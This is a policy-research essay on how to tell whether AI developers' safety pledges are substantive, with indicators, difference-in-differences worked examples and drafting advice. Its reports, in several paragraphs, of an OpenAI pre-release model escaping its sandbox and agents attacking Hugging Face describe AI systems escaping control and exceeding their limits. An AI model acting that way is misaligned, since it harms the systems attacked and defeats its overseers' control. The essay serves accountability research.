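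*Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a review of research on companies' climate pledges, proposes judging pledges by intent, effort and results. The four tests leave out intent because outsiders can rarely observe it, and because holding back a dangerous model counts as real action even if the company only wants to avoid a lawsuit. Results would be the best measure, but nobody can count prevented catastrophes, so most of the indicators below measure effort.

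### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Data source | What counts as substantive | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time before the enforcement date | Archived web pages, release dates, dated company records | The practice works months before a regulator can impose fines | Publish a document early and change the practice later |
| Share of adoption in the last weeks | The same dates for every company the law covers | Companies adopt throughout the transition period | Publish an incomplete version early and finish it at the deadline |
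| Releases delayed or changed | Announced launch dates, safety reports, staff accounts | The company holds back or alters a product it could have sold, because of a threshold it set beforehand | Describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision |
| Outside evaluators' access and freedom to publish | Contracts, evaluators' own reports | Evaluators get enough time and access, and can publish criticism without permission | Pick friendly evaluators, narrow their task or give them a few days |
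| Staff and budget with authority to stop a launch | Budgets, minutes of decisions, staff interviews | A named team has stopped or delayed a launch | Relabel existing staff, or create a veto that nobody uses |
| Incident reports filed | Regulators' records, company disclosures, accounts from victims and the press | The company finds and reports incidents before outsiders do | Define incidents narrowly, or monitor less |
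| Product tests passed | Repeated tests of the versions that customers use | Every version passes before the law requires it | Fix only the products or prompts that testers use |
| Persistence after a law is delayed or a government changes | Successive versions of policies, repeated tests, staffing | The practice continues when the pressure falls | Keep the document but cut the staff, or weaken it through small edits |

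Lead time is the enforcement date minus the date of the first good evidence that the practice was working. Researchers can measure bunching before the deadline by dividing the share of adoption that came in the final weeks by those weeks' share of the transition period. An even pace gives a ratio of 1. Before the GDPR applied, half of popular websites updated their privacy policies in roughly the last 4 percent of the transition, a ratio of about 12. The ratio means little when there are only a handful of companies, or when a duty falls due with each product, such as publishing training-data summaries. For duties tied to each product, lateness is the better measure.

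In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED. The pause presumably slowed the company's work, but almost any developer, with or without a pledge, would stop a model that had just escaped. A delay is better evidence that a company is keeping its pledge if the company wrote down the threshold for delaying before it ran the test, and if nothing had yet gone publicly wrong.

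**Outside evaluation.** The number of outside evaluations is a poor measure of real adoption, because developers usually control the terms. Evaluators mostly get in when a company invites or pays them (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). They typically get limited access, technical information and time (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can influence when and whether findings appear. Better measures are how many days evaluators had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and whether they could publish without the developer's approval. A list of evaluations with no criticism at all is a reason for suspicion.

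**Authority to stop a launch.** In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for empowering trust and safety teams if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, partly because they built the teams' assessments into their pre-launch process. Inflection scored badly on most other indicators, so authority on paper is not enough to show real adoption. An auditor could ask when the team last stopped a launch and what happened next.

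Telling real adoption from cosmetic adoption takes access to internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that include governance records and staff interviews, and they define four levels of assurance. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and the highest would rule out significant deception by the company.

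The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July 2026, agents running on such models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but even if they are false, nobody could have checked the assurances by reading OpenAI's published policies.

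More incident reports can mean that a company has more accidents, looks harder for them or is more honest about them. OpenAI disclosed six further incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. A company that disclosed none might be safer or might not have looked for incidents.

Official records can't yet distinguish real adoption from cosmetic adoption. Developers file incident reports confidentially with California's Office of Emergency Services. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so outsiders can't count the reports from each company. Even the office's own count would miss important cases. State officials told Mission Local that the Hugging Face attack hadn't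 triggered the law's reporting duty. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law.

A better indicator is the share of known incidents that the company itself discovered. The Hugging Face attack counts against OpenAI by this measure, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The measure still misses incidents that nobody noticed, but a company can't improve its score by monitoring less.

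One test of real adoption is whether written promises last. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the best method so far for tracking this. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. When developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75 percent of the time. They also added 173 commitments. If these additions count as changes, slightly under half of all changes were weakenings, so the frameworks didn't simply shrink.

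Companies' accounts of these revisions are not a reliable source of data. Zhu found that companies failed to fully identify 64 percent of material changes, or 30 percent if naming the general type of commitment counts as identifying a change. They left out weakenings more often than improvements. Anthropic fully identified only 28 of 86 changes in its long explanation of its February 2026 rewrite. Claude models did much of the coding of the changes, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies studied. No second person coded the changes independently, but Zhu published the texts and codes, so others can check them.

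Companies can also drop promises that have nothing to do with an upcoming law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military uses of their models, gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A researcher who checked only once, in 2024, would have recorded all four bans as firm.

### Estimating the pledge effect

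Suppose researchers choose one practice, such as giving outside evaluators access to a model before release, and measure it when developers sign a pledge and again two years later.

| | At signing | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Other companies | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 20 points | **10 points** |

Comparing the two groups' changes, as researchers did for the pollution programmes, gives an estimated pledge effect of 10 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Crediting the pledge with the signers' whole 40-point rise would ignore the 30-point rise among non-signers. Comparing the groups only at the end would give 20 points, but half of that gap was there at the start.

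The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge, with signatories also rising by 30 points, to 50 percent. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call this parallel movement the key assumption.

Whether two adoption trends are parallel depends on the scale used to measure them. Signatories went from one adopter for every four non-adopters at signing to six for every four two years later. Other companies went from one for every nine to six for every nine. The odds of adoption rose sixfold in both groups. Measured in odds, then, the pledge had no effect. Odds are often the more natural scale when a practice is spreading from a low level, so researchers should choose a scale, and defend it, before they see the data.

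**Selection** can make the estimate too high. Suppose that in a period of the same length before signing, signatories had risen from 12 to 20 percent and other companies only from 8 to 10, a difference of 6 points. If that difference continued after signing, it would account for 6 of the 10 points, and the pledge for 4. Roth and colleagues recommend reporting how large such a difference would have to be to overturn the result. Here, the trends after signing would have to differ by about 1.7 times as much as before, so the result is not very robust.

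Anticipation complicates this correction. Signatories may have improved faster before signing because they were preparing to sign. Their early gain would then be part of the pledge effect, which would be 16 points instead of 4. The same data support both corrections. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) addresses this problem, in which a gap before the start may reflect anticipation, different underlying trends or both. Dated internal records could help, for example by showing that a company began the work only after officials invited it to sign.

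Anticipation of the law causes a different error. Signatories may sell more in Europe and so respond more strongly to the AI Act. If the Act alone would have raised their adoption by 37 points and other companies' by 30, it would account for 7 of the 10 points and the pledge for only 3. This could happen even if both groups had followed the same trend before signing. Roth and colleagues give the example of boys' and girls' average heights, which rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Comparing the two groups could wrongly attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13.

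The law can also hide a real effect of the pledge. If it pushes both groups to 95 percent adoption by the enforcement date, signatories that started at 20 percent will have gained 75 points, and other companies that started at 10 percent will have gained 85. The pledge's estimated effect would be minus 10 points, even if it had led signatories to adopt the practice a year earlier. Researchers should therefore measure adoption several times during the transition period.

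**Spillover** to companies that didn't sign usually makes the estimate too low. If 5 points of their 30-point rise came from copying signatories, they would have risen by only 25 points without the pledge, and the true effect on signatories would be 15 points rather than 10. But if the pledge took pressure off non-signatories, they would have done more without it, and the estimate would be too high.

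### What to do with so few companies

When a pledge has only ten signatories, an effect of 10 percentage points amounts to a difference of one company. The calculation therefore works much better for the AI Pact, which has many more signatories, than for pledges by the largest developers.

Roth and colleagues describe permutation tests, which compare the actual result with the results from every other way of dividing the same companies into signatories and non-signatories. Of the seven large developers in the comparison of training-data summaries, only Meta rejected the Code of Practice outright. Even if Meta had published last, the chance of that would have been one in seven if signing made no difference. With three signatories and three other companies, there are 20 ways to divide them, so even the clearest possible result would arise by chance 5 percent of the time. These tests also treat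 signing as random, which it isn't.

For the largest developers, a dated case history is more useful. The researcher takes one decision, lists its possible causes (the pledge, a law, a competitor's release, an accident) and works out when the company should have acted under each. Archived documents and interviews can rule out some of these causes. Companies replace and withdraw documents, so researchers need to save each one when it appears. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same address or version label. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the portal that hosts it, so outsiders can't check the framework's list of changes.

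Staggered deadlines let researchers compare how one company prepares different products. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to hiring software eight months before they apply to AI in medical devices. If a company that makes both prepares each product shortly before its own deadline, it is probably responding to the law. If it prepares both soon after signing a pledge, the pledge is a better explanation, though the company may just find it cheaper to do everything at once.

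Standards are also arriving at different times. The one published in October 2026 covers quality management, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament. If companies now start building quality management systems but don't work on the other requirements, the missing standards were probably a real obstacle. Late standards were a poor excuse for waiting if companies don't work on quality management either.

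Staggered signing helps in a similar way. Researchers can compare companies that joined the AI Pact in September 2024 with those that joined in spring 2025, using only the months before the second group signed. Because both groups were willing to sign, this reduces the selection problem, but it doesn't eliminate it, since early signatories often differ from late ones.

Researchers should also publish their scoring rubric before they collect evidence, including the indicators, scoring dates, and rules for missing information. Otherwise they can unintentionally choose measures that make signatories look good or bad. Scoring still requires judgement even with a fixed rubric. Zhu froze the coding rules only after a first attempt had exposed gaps in them, and coders still disagreed about what counts as announcing a change. Zhu handled this well by reporting the strict and lenient figures side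 by side.

### How drafters can make a pledge testable

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. A promise to "conduct external red-teaming" states neither. A testable version might promise to give two outside organisations access to the model for at least 30 days before release and let them publish their findings within 60 days afterwards.

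Two disputes over OpenAI's compliance with California's law show that some accusations are easier to check than others. In February 2026 a watchdog said the company had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Settling that dispute means interpreting the law and judging how the company handled the model. In September the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That accusation is much easier to check, because it depends on whether the assessments are public.

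Commitments should also fit the companies that make them. Wang and colleagues point to a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms. The drawback of precise commitments is that companies may do only what the text requires or refuse to sign, although a refusal is at least informative.

Each signatory should provide a baseline when it signs, stating for every commitment whether it already does the work, had planned it or is promising something new. It should also deposit dated evidence, which makes it harder to understate current work so that later progress looks larger. Officials should collect the same information from some companies that decline to sign, or at least archive what those companies publish. A baseline takes little work to record at signing but is very hard to reconstruct two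 years later, so the companies now adopting the new US framework should provide theirs immediately.

Published reports should follow one format, with a row for each commitment showing what the company did, when, and where readers can verify it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments alongside its actions. The format needs definitions, because companies judge themselves generously. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its White House promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information shared beyond what was public.

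Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change made the commitment stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. The EU's AI Office could start without a new rule, because signatories of the Code of Practice must already send it each update to their safety frameworks within five business days.

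One sign of real adoption is that a named body checks companies' claims. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, California's SB 53 is meant to let companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 support ARI's argument, since the Attorney General opened an investigation only after the attack on Hugging Face.

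A pledge should name the organisation that will check it, and guarantee that organisation access and the right to publish its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing access rights in advance, and warns that a developer can undermine evaluators' independence by controlling their notes and records. A checker that depends on the company for its next contract also has a reason to be lenient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists possible remedies, including pooled funding, regulators' lists that rotate auditors between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

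The pledge should also specify what happens when the checker finds a breach. A voluntary scheme can't fine anyone, but it can set a deadline for the company's response, publish the finding, and remove the company from the list of signatories, giving the date and reason.
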